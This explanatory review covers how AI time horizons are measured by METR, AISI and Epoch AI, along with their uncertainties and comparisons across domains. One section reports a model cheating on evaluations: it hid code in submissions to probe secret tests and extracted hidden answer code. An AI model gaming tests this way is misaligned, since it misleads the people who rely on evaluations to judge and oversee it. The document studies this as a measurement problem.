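*How to game the METR plot* raises the possibility that a horizon adds little information beyond the agent's average score. The mathematics partly supports this. At the best fit, the curve predicts the same weighted number of successes as the agent achieved. If every agent's curve had the same slope, the horizon would depend only on the weighted average score, which the curve would convert into minutes. The conversion is still useful, because "two hours" is easier to interpret than "58%". But an agent that passes only security tasks could have the same horizon as one that passes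 only machine learning tasks of the same lengths, even if each agent's curve has its own slope, because the formula has no term for the domain.

METR tested several kinds of curve by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting agents' results on it. A logistic curve with one slope for all models predicted best, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information. So although two agents with the same 50% horizon can differ in reliability, a gap between their published 80% horizons may be partly chance.

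The 80% figure is not an independent measurement either. Kwa explains that a curve with only two adjustable numbers cannot fit high and low success rates separately. An agent that improves on tasks it usually fails may therefore get a flatter curve, which can lower its 80% horizon. One commenter on *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* thinks that estimates of 80% horizons currently depend heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions.

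The formula can also give a 99% horizon, which is about five minutes for the steeper agent in the example and 36 seconds for the flatter one. METR does not publish 99% horizons. Kwa estimates that measuring them would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of the tasks faulty. If 2% were faulty, a perfect agent would score only 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

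### The interval around the figure

METR has only about 230 tasks in about 80 families, and a different set would have given a different horizon. To estimate how different, METR uses the bootstrap, which builds imaginary suites out of the real one. The computer draws task families at random, returning each to the pool after it is drawn, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each chosen family and attempts within each chosen task the same way, and fits a new curve to the result. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times. The confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

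The computer draws families first because tasks in a family resemble one another. Suppose a suite contains 20 similar crossword tasks. If the computer drew tasks one by one, almost every imaginary suite would contain many crosswords, and the horizon would look more certain than it is. Drawing families first produces some suites with no crosswords.

The intervals are wide. On the current suite, METR puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. Its earlier estimate, on the original suite, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an even wider interval. Commenting on that estimate, Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

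Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than these intervals suggest. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* complains that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and is obviously more capable. But both models attempted the same tasks, and the published intervals don't allow for this because METR resamples each model separately. If two people run the same course and its exact length is unknown, it can be clear who was faster even though their speeds are uncertain. However, Kwa says that the error bars for comparisons are only "a bit smaller", and he sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the last one.

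The interval also leaves out errors in the human times. METR estimates, from tasks that several people completed, that 80% of individual attempt times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. When staff estimate a length without a successful human attempt, the factor is about four. The longest recorded times are likely to be too long, because tasks often rank among the longest partly through error. This would make the strongest models' horizons too high. Ignoring failed human attempts has the opposite effect, since it makes hard tasks look shorter.

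To estimate the effect of noise in the task lengths, METR's analyst added more random error to them, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. With METR's usual curve, this correction lowered the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by roughly 25–40%. The analyst put little weight on the exact size of this correction and could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

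### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon does not mean the agent runs for two hours. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look up less.

An agent may reliably succeed at some tasks near its time horizon and reliably fail at others, rather than having an even chance on each one. METR looked at GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them and always failed on about a third. Its results varied between attempts only on the remaining third.

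This matters to anyone who plans to run an agent several times and keep the best result. If every attempt were a coin toss, five attempts would produce at least one success 97% of the time. With a pattern like GPT-5's, five attempts would succeed on about two-thirds of the tasks, and further attempts would hardly help. It would be more useful to know which third the agent always fails, but a single horizon doesn't identify those tasks.

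Kwa and colleagues measured the horizon of METR's human testers in the same way and got about 1.5 hours, although the testers were paid for up to eight hours per task. They consider this figure artificially low because the pay scheme encouraged people to give up and move on. An agent whose horizon passes 1.5 hours has not overtaken skilled people in the ordinary sense, and an agent with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do what an employee does in a day.

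An agent may be too unreliable to use even on tasks shorter than its time horizon. Kwa points out that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, especially when mistakes are serious and hard to spot. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work people can hand over, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix.

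METR's figure also applies only to the kinds of work in its suite. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

### Running out of long tasks

An ordinary benchmark becomes useless when scores bunch together near the top. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that a time horizon instead becomes very uncertain. To find where success falls to 50%, METR needs some tasks that the agent passes and others that it fails. Once the agent can do most of the long tasks, very little evidence limits how high its horizon could be. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, although no task in the suite takes a person more than about 30 hours.

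At this point a single task can change an estimate a great deal. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14 and a half hours to 8 or 20. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded suite as nearly saturated. In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with the warning about measurements above 16 hours.

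Decisions about the analysis also matter more, as METR found when it corrected a mistake in March 2026. Its software had used regularisation, a common technique that penalises extreme values in a fit. The penalty grew with the square of the slope, so it made every curve slightly too flat. A strong agent passes most of the suite, so most of the evidence about it is on the high part of the curve. Flattening its curve moves the 50% point towards longer tasks, where there is little data to correct it. When METR made the penalty negligible, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%. For weak models, the old penalty had tended to make the 50% horizon too short.

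METR's analyst then tried about a dozen other reasonable ways of drawing the curve. For recent models, these lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Most of the results stayed inside the published intervals, though partly because the intervals are so wide. The choice of tasks remained the largest source of uncertainty.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. Lee calculates that one human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues had turned to newer tests. Their update describes AI research abilities as "getting harder to measure".

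### When the agent cheats

METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and the results show how much a time horizon can depend on a scoring decision. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had run on its standard scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code detailing the expected answer.

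| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The largest estimate is about 24 times the smallest, and METR does not consider any of the three robust. Counting the cheating attempts as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several long tasks, which are the ones METR most needs, so the top of the interval reaches more than five years of full-time work. Leaving them out also means assuming that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on others of similar length, although it may have cheated because the tasks were too hard to solve honestly.

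The usual rule is the most defensible, because it credits the model only with tasks it solved properly. But METR believes prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A better-worded instruction could therefore raise a model's horizon without changing its ability.

METR judged GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities from other evidence, namely the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It concluded that the model was not far beyond existing models in software and research. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

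### Witkin's criticisms and Kwa's note

Some critics see more serious problems than wide intervals. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He first objects that the tasks are unrealistic, relying largely on differences from real work that METR itself had listed. When METR divided its tasks by how messy they were, no model passed more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

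Kwa concedes most of the premise in his note. But the 30% figure is less decisive than it looks, because success rates also depend on how long the tasks are, and the models tested were those available by early 2025. Kwa and colleagues also found that models improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks. That gives the trend some support, but no reason to think that a model with a two-hour horizon on these tasks would have the same horizon on ordinary work. Witkin is right on that point, and Naam's comparison with real work at OpenAI and Google supports him.

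Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. About 34% of all HCAST tasks have public solutions. He could identify 35 of the 46 HCAST families in the original suite. Of these, 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks without solutions. METR has since recalculated the horizons without the tasks it counts as public, which are 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks in the current suite and all five RE-Bench tasks. Most 50% horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, some up and some down.

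The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 passed four of those tasks on 86–100% of attempts, compared with 0–50% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple tests. The analyst suspects that Opus 4.6 is just good at this kind of optimisation problem. The check makes it unlikely that leaked answers caused the general rise in horizons, though it could only detect exposure to the tasks that METR counts as public.

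Witkin's most serious objection concerns the human times. METR found its testers mainly through its employees' professional contacts, and the original suite had only about three successful attempts per task. He also objects that METR paid people by the hour, so they earned more by working slowly.

The objection about pay is the weakest, because METR also paid bonuses. Testers who completed a task received a bonus of half their hourly rate times the average time people spent on it, and the fastest received a further bonus of the full rate times that average. At $100 an hour, the bonuses on a task averaging four hours would be $200 for finishing and another $400 for being fastest. A tester who wasted an hour would earn an extra $100 but risk losing the $400 bonus. Testers with no hope of being fastest would still have had little reason to hurry.

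Using only three attempts per task causes limited error. If individual times vary as much as METR estimates, averaging three of them puts 80% of task lengths within a factor of about 1.8 of the truth, and these errors partly cancel over many tasks. Errors from the choice of testers don't cancel, because they affect every task. The testers came from strong universities and METR's own circle, so they may be faster than the average engineer, which would make the horizons too short. They were also new to each task, which would make the horizons too long, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

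Kwa's main defence is that the paper was meant to measure how fast horizons grow, not the exact horizon of any model. If every human time is double what it should be, every horizon is also doubled, but the doubling time stays the same. In Kwa and colleagues' forecast of when models will reach a one-month horizon, halving the starting horizon delays the date by about 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time delays it by 4.8 years.

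This answers much of Witkin's criticism of the long-run trend, but estimates of recent growth are less certain. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's, pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human times, so a consistent error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR revised the suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

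The defence is also little help to someone who wants to know what a particular agent can do alone, because that depends on the level of the horizon. An error that affects every human time equally changes the level, even though it leaves the trend intact.

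## How time horizons differ between domains

METR's suite covers software, machine learning and security, so its time horizons don't show how long an agent can work in other fields. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, used chess to show how much the choice of field matters. A speculative version of METR's analysis would give modern chess computers a horizon of decades and those of the early 1990s a horizon of hours or days, even though the 1990s computers couldn't do a day of office work.

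Ho's opposite example was OSWorld, which tests simple tasks on a desktop computer. People took a median of 112 seconds per task and succeeded at about 73% of them. In May 2025 the best AI system completed 42.5%, although METR was then estimating time horizons of more than an hour on software tasks.

### Estimating horizons from published scores

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared time horizons across a wider range of work. METR ran very few new tests. It used nine existing benchmarks for which it could estimate how long the tasks take humans and find published scores for many leading models. The benchmarks' subjects included science, mathematics contests, programming, computer use and video. The comparison also included Tesla's driver-assistance system.

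For benchmarks with scores for individual tasks, or at least for easy, medium and hard groups, METR fitted its usual curve of success rate against the time tasks take humans, and estimated both the horizon and the slope. Many leaderboards give only one overall percentage, which isn't enough to estimate both, so METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own suite, and searched for the horizon at which the curve would predict the published score.

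Suppose an agent scores 80% on a benchmark whose tasks all take a person ten minutes. Assuming a slope of 0.6 gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, but the true horizon is 22 minutes if the slope is actually 1.2 and about four hours if it is 0.3. An agent that scores 50% has a horizon of ten minutes whatever the slope. Assuming the wrong slope therefore causes a small error when the score is near 50% and a large one when it is close to 0% or 100%.

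METR tested the shortcut on its own suite, where it had better estimates for comparison. The results were usually within 25% of those estimates and always within a factor of two. The shortcut was less accurate on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles with a slope much steeper than 0.6, where it greatly overestimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini.

METR also had to correct for guessing on multiple-choice questions. The usual formula for such a correction is:

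success rate = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*

Here *p* is the probability from the ordinary curve, and *c* is the chance of a lucky guess. METR set *c* to zero for open questions, to 1/*n* for questions with *n* options, and to 1/1000 for the AIME, an American mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. On a four-option test, a model is then right 62.5% of the time on tasks exactly as long as its horizon.

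The human completion times are the weakest part of the data. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, came with time estimates from two experts per question. For OSWorld, METR used the lengths of recorded demonstrations. For LiveCodeBench, Kwa assumed typical times of 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard puzzles, based on how long similar ones took him when he prepared for job interviews.

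For some benchmarks, METR also divided a task's time by the human success rate, so tasks that people often failed count as longer. For example, the AIME has 15 questions and lasts three hours. Kwa assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, which puts the longest at about 24 minutes. He estimated that his reference person, a strong contestant who gets about ten questions right, would solve this last question only 10% of the time, so it counts as a task of about four hours.

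METR didn't make this adjustment for its own suite, where it ignores failed human attempts, so its software horizons may look too short compared with those for mathematics.

### Levels and growth rates

| Kind of work | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own suite | about 100 minutes | about 4 months |
| Science questions, mathematics contests and programming puzzles | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
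| Computer use (OSWorld and WebArena) | 40–100 times shorter, so roughly 1–2.5 minutes | similar to the above |
| Tesla's driver assistance | no figure stated | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | not meaningful | not meaningful |

Time horizons on METR's own suite were in the middle of the range for text-based subjects, which is some evidence that its software results were not a fluke. Time horizons for computer use were far shorter but were growing about as fast. At four months per doubling, a fiftyfold gap amounts to just under two years of progress, so METR put computer use about two years behind the text-based subjects.

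In the discussion under Ho's essay, one commenter expected slower progress on benchmarks that resemble economically valuable work. Kwa predicted that these benchmarks would be harder by a constant factor but that models would improve on them at a similar rate. Computer use fits his prediction well. Driving doesn't, because its 20-month doubling time means growth of about 50% a year, while a four-month doubling time means an eightfold increase a year.

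METR calculated the driving figure differently. It took the average distance Teslas drove before the human driver had to take over, as recorded by a website that collects reports from owners, and converted it into minutes. If drivers take over at a constant rate, once every 100 minutes on average, there is a 50% chance of driving for 69 minutes without a takeover. Owners may use the system only on roads where they trust it, which would make the estimated horizon too long. METR also thinks that Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the data needed for the calculation. The slow growth in the driving horizon may therefore reflect Tesla's progress more than that of self-driving cars in general.

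METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, but it could only study domains that had benchmarks, and researchers may tend to build benchmarks for skills that models are about to learn. Almost nothing in the study resembled management or nursing, which METR names as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Computer use was the only domain with a very short horizon, so the study couldn't show whether weak domains generally catch up.

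#### How much a difference in level means

Time horizons can also differ between two tests of similar work. WeirdML is a benchmark in which models write code to solve unusual machine learning problems. In early 2026, horizons estimated from it were almost four times as long as METR's, though both doubled about every five months. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes about ten months. A fourfold difference between mathematics and software, for example, is therefore weak evidence that models are better at one than the other, because it could come from the choice of tasks or the method of estimating human times. A gap of 40 to 100 times is much harder to explain this way.

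Kwa's two-minute horizon for making coffee is an even looser comparison. Fitting a curve requires tasks of many lengths, and making coffee is a single task, so the figure works better as an illustration than as a measurement. It does suggest that a software horizon would be a misleading guide to physical work. At 2025 levels, the same AI could have had a horizon of well over an hour for programming and two minutes in a kitchen.

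### When longer tasks are not harder

Time horizons are based on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are also harder for models. METR tested this with the slope, *β*. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure (failures divided by successes) by e^*β*, so a slope of 0.6 multiplies them by 1.82. METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half of the models on it had a slope below 0.25, which multiplies the odds by only 1.28.

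The agent that scores 80% on ten-minute tasks shows why a minimum slope is necessary. Its 50% horizon is nearly eight hours if the slope is 0.25, but about 2,500 hours if the slope is 0.1. The second estimate is more than a year of full-time work, inferred entirely from ten-minute tasks. When the slope is shallow, a small error in it can change the estimated horizon by months.

Video-MME, a test of questions about videos, did not pass. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Its odds of failure only about doubled, although the longer videos were dozens of times the length of the short ones. Extending the trend to a 50% success rate would have given a time horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but no video in the benchmark is longer than an hour. On another video test, GPT-4o did slightly worse on clips of 8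 to 15 seconds than on clips of 15 to 60 seconds.

METR's explanation is that questions about longer videos don't necessarily take more steps to answer. Each extra stage of a programming task adds to the chance of failure, but a question about a film may depend on the same two or three scenes whether the film lasts ten minutes or an hour.

METR ran GPT-4o-mini on CG-Bench to check whether irrelevant footage was hiding an effect of length on success rate. The benchmark's 3,000 questions are labelled with the length of the footage needed to answer them. Each doubling of that length lowered the success rate by about 0.9 percentage points, and the confidence interval included zero.

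The price of freelance software jobs on SWE-Lancer also failed to predict difficulty. In both cases METR used a figure that was easy to look up in place of human working time. A person can skip to the relevant part of a video, so a question about an hour-long video may take only a few minutes to answer. Human working times might predict difficulty better, but METR could find none for the video tests. Until someone collects them, the percentage of video questions a model answers correctly is more informative than a time horizon. For SWE-Lancer, METR suggests using the share of the available money that a model earns.

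A benchmark can also stop passing the test as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, longer questions seemed much harder for GPT-4 Turbo, but length made little difference to the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Once a model answers most questions correctly, its remaining failures may be due more to faulty answer keys than to length. METR therefore left out individual results with slopes below 0.25, even when the benchmark as a whole was suitable.

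METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, so it couldn't apply the slope test. The finding that computer use was far behind therefore relied on an assumed slope of 0.6. The estimate of a short horizon was still fairly reliable, because the best scores in early 2025 were not far from 50%. But nobody had shown that longer computer tasks were harder for agents as consistently as a time horizon requires.

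### Computer use since 2025

Models have now solved most of the original OSWorld tasks. The Italian technology article *GPT-5.4 supera l'uomo nei task desktop* (Digitalic, March 2026) reported that GPT-5.4 had scored 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the test, compared with 72.4% for humans. It also cited Epoch AI's caution that about 15% of the tasks needed only typed commands and no graphical interface, and another 30% allowed shortcuts with Python scripts. By August, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% and the best agent of any kind 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

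Scores this high on two-minute tasks are weak evidence of how well a model handles longer work. XLANG Lab, which maintains OSWorld, and its collaborators therefore built a new benchmark of 108 tasks, described in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as in the original. In one task, the agent must claim travel expenses by following a written guide, finding the right amounts in receipts and checking them against a bank account. Partway through, a new email changes what the agent has to do. The agent must also notice an inconsistency and ask the user about it.

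OSWorld 2.0 has two scores that are easy to confuse. Its tasks average about 27 checkpoints. The all-or-nothing score is the percentage of tasks in which the agent passed every checkpoint, while the partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed. Epoch AI charts the all-or-nothing score, which is also closer to a time horizon because time horizons depend on finished tasks.

| System | All-or-nothing | Partial | Who ran the test, and how |
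|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | Benchmark's developers, June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Benchmark's developers, June 2026 |
| Simular Sai | 28.25% | 73.0% | Simular, which helped create the benchmark |
| GPT-6 Astra | not reported | 72.6% | OpenAI, on an offline subset |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |

The details of the last three rows come from Steel.dev, which runs a leaderboard of computer-use results. They show that OpenAI's 72.6% for Astra is a partial score. The matching partial score for Opus 4.8 is 54.8%, and using its 20.6% instead would make Astra look more than three times as good. Even the comparison of partial scores is loose, because Astra attempted only some of the tasks.

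Fable 5.1's all-or-nothing score is twice that of Opus 4.8, but Anthropic changed the tasks and the grading, so nobody can tell how much of the increase is due to the model. Agents have probably become better at finishing these tasks since June, but the only evidence comes from companies testing their own systems under different conditions.

Partial credit doesn't always raise an agent's score. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides over 300 computer tasks into more than 2,800 subgoals and uses language models to judge whether agents achieved them. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% by this method, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld, which counts only the final result. An agent may sometimes reach the right result without completing the steps the annotators expected.

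#### Do longer computer tasks defeat agents more often?

*OSWorld 2.0* gives all-or-nothing results by human time, which METR lacked for the original benchmark.

| Human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% |
| 45–90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| 90–137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 137–163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| 163–360 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% |

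Longer tasks are clearly harder overall, but most of the drop in success rate comes after about 137 minutes. Below that, length makes little difference. GPT-5.5 completed six of the 25 shortest tasks and four of the 24 that take between 90 and 137 minutes. If typical tasks in those two groups take 25 and 110 minutes, the slope between them is about 0.2, which is below METR's minimum. But the model completed so few tasks that two fewer successes on the short ones would have removed most of the difference, and two more would have raised the slope to about 0.4.

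Neither model came close to 50% success in any group. Their 50% horizons would therefore be shorter than most of the tasks in the benchmark, and the estimates would depend on whether the curve holds outside the data.

The benchmark's developers concluded that trends in time horizons for software transfer only partially to computer use. For each task, they compared the time people need with agents' average partial score. Of the tasks that take a person over two hours, 76.3% were also hard for agents. But of those that take under half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for agents and 44.4% were hard. One obstacle was a pop-up that moves around the screen. People close it easily, but an agent that works from occasional screenshots clicks where the button used to be.

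This evidence is suggestive but limited. The published percentages imply that the group of tasks people find quick had only nine tasks, so the 11.1% represents a single task. The human times are also rough, because two annotators chose ranges such as "10–30 min" or "2–5 hours" and the developers combined the midpoints. Errors in these times would weaken the apparent link between task length and difficulty even if the true link were strong.

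*OS-Omni* (2026), which introduces a benchmark covering several operating systems, describes how people and agents struggle with different parts of computer use. People cope easily with small interface changes but are slow at repetitive data entry. Agents can be efficient when the screen is simple and the goal is explicit, but they struggle with crowded layouts and with checking that a file was really saved. A benchmark with a lot of data entry would therefore give agents a longer time horizon than one full of pop-ups, even if both tested "computer use". *OS-Omni* recommends that people and models start from the same setup and that the same program score them, which would at least make the human times comparable.

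#### Whether the gap has narrowed

METR hasn't repeated its comparison with these newer results, but its shortcut for overall scores gives a rough estimate. If every task is of median length and the slope is 0.6, Claude Opus 4.8's 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified implies a horizon of about 17 minutes, after METR's adjustment for human failures. The model's all-or-nothing score on OSWorld 2.0 implies about 20 minutes. On METR's own task suite, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for the slightly older Claude Opus 4.6, around 35 to 45 times as long.

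Taken at face value, this gap is near the lower end of the 2025 range. The time horizon for computer use would then have grown from a minute or two to perhaps 15 minutes, while the horizon for software grew about as quickly and remained much longer than it. The two estimates for Opus 4.8 agree more closely than one might expect from such different benchmarks.

The agreement may be luck. Both scores are far from 50%, so the estimates depend heavily on the assumed slope. With a slope of 0.4, the first estimate would rise to about 43 minutes and the second would fall to about 9. The results by task length also give little support for any single slope. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide that this uncertainty alone could make the gap several times smaller or larger. The data fit Kwa's prediction of a constant gap, but they are too uncertain to rule out some narrowing or widening. From September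 onwards there is even less evidence, because METR's suite can no longer measure the best models and the leading OSWorld 2.0 scores come from different versions of the test.

### Security horizons at 80% reliability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has estimated time horizons for cybersecurity from its own tests. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, describes a suite of self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

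AISI reports the 80% horizon and limits the model to 2.5 million tokens per task. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so the limit restricts how much it can think and act. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

| Date of estimate | Doubling time of the 80% security horizon | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
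| February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| May 2026 | Two new models well above both trends | no new rate given |

The two models were Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI said it was unclear whether they marked an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. The February estimate doesn't depend on any one model. Leaving out each model in turn gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

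The new models' horizons are very uncertain because AISI had almost no tasks hard enough for them to fail. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. These results are good evidence that both models exceeded the old trend, but they can't show by how much.

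Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The limit applies equally to every model, but it means the figures underestimate what a model can do with more tokens. Recent models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so the limit probably also hides some of the growth in time horizons. AISI found separate evidence of rapid progress in May, when a newer version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both of its simulated networks, where AISI allows up to 100 million tokens.

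To compare its trend with METR's, AISI calculated a doubling time from METR's 80% horizons since late 2024 and got 4.2 months, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. This is close to AISI's own 4.7 months, although the two organisations used different tasks and human experts, and somewhat different sets of models. Some overlap is expected because METR's suite also contains security tasks.

The agreement is only about how fast horizons are growing. The 80% horizons on AISI's and METR's tasks can't be compared directly, because METR gives models enough computing budget for their performance to level off, while AISI deliberately stops them earlier. A model with a one-hour horizon on METR's suite and a half-hour horizon on AISI's could still be better at security than at software.

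## How much of a model's performance is general

Measuring a time horizon requires knowing how long tasks take people, and those times are hard to find outside software and hard to compare between fields. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead uses only models' benchmark scores to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on one scale. This works only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so how well the index fits the scores is some evidence of how general the models' performance is.

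### How Epoch AI fits the index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, predict a model's score on a benchmark with this formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), where *x* = *α* × (*C* − *D*)

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* (alpha) is the benchmark's slope. This is the same logistic function that METR uses for time horizons. When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its predicted score is 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the benchmark should score 73% and a model two units above it 88%. With a slope of 2, a model only one unit above should score 88%. A benchmark has a steep slope when its tasks are about equally hard, because a small increase in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

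Without human times as a starting point, Epoch AI must work out the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. It can do this because many models have taken several of the same tests. Suppose there are two benchmarks, both with a slope of 1:

| | Older benchmark | Newer benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 50% | not tested |
| Model Y | 88% | 27% |
| Model Z | not tested | 73% |

Model X is level with the older benchmark. Model Y is two units above the older benchmark and one unit below the newer one, so the newer benchmark is three units harder. Model Z is one unit above the newer benchmark and therefore four units above X, although X and Z were never tested on the same benchmark. This comparison depends entirely on Y, so if Y's developer had trained it specially for the older benchmark, Z's lead over X would look larger than it is.

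Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with three or fewer scores. They then searched for the values that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty for extreme values.

The benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero point or unit, so researchers have to fix two numbers themselves. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older language test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. It could just as well have chosen 30 and 50, so the 15% difference between the scores doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15%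 more capable.

The choice of benchmarks also affects what "general" means. Ho and colleagues think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They use one average score per benchmark, not the results on individual questions, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its domain.

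### Finding specialisation in the residuals

A residual is the difference between a model's actual score and the score the formula predicts. If the formula predicts 73% and the model scores 85%, the residual is 12 percentage points, and the model is better at that benchmark than expected from its overall capability.

Most residuals are fairly small. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' predictions explained an average of 81% of the variation in models' results. Some of the larger residuals follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairing real code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

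Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic focuses more on code and Google DeepMind more on images. Their caution is reasonable, because a residual can partly reflect how a tester ran the model. Many of the scores came from outside sources that used different scaffolds for different models.

Epoch AI uses a similar idea in its indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. But Epoch AI scales all the domain indices to the same level as the general one, so readers can use them to tell whether one model is unusually good at mathematics for its overall level, but not whether models as a group are better at mathematics than at cybersecurity.

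Residuals also matter for predicting autonomy. Ho and colleagues compared overall capability with METR's time horizons, fitting a line to about 60% of the models that had both and checking it on the rest. Their result was:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × *C* − 4.58)

An overall score accounted for 85% of the variation in models' time horizons, measured in doublings. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%, so the overall score was a better guide to a model's time horizon than most single tests.

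The formula was less reliable for comparing particular models. It gives GPT-5 about 181 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 37, a ratio of nearly five. METR's estimates at the time were about 137 minutes and one hour, a ratio of a little over two. The overall score ranked the two models correctly but did not reflect how well Claude 3.7 Sonnet did on long software tasks relative to its general level.

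### How closely benchmarks agree

A simpler way to look for general ability is to check whether different benchmarks rank models in the same order. Epoch AI calculated the rank correlation for each pair in a set of benchmarks. A rank correlation is 1 when two benchmarks give the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

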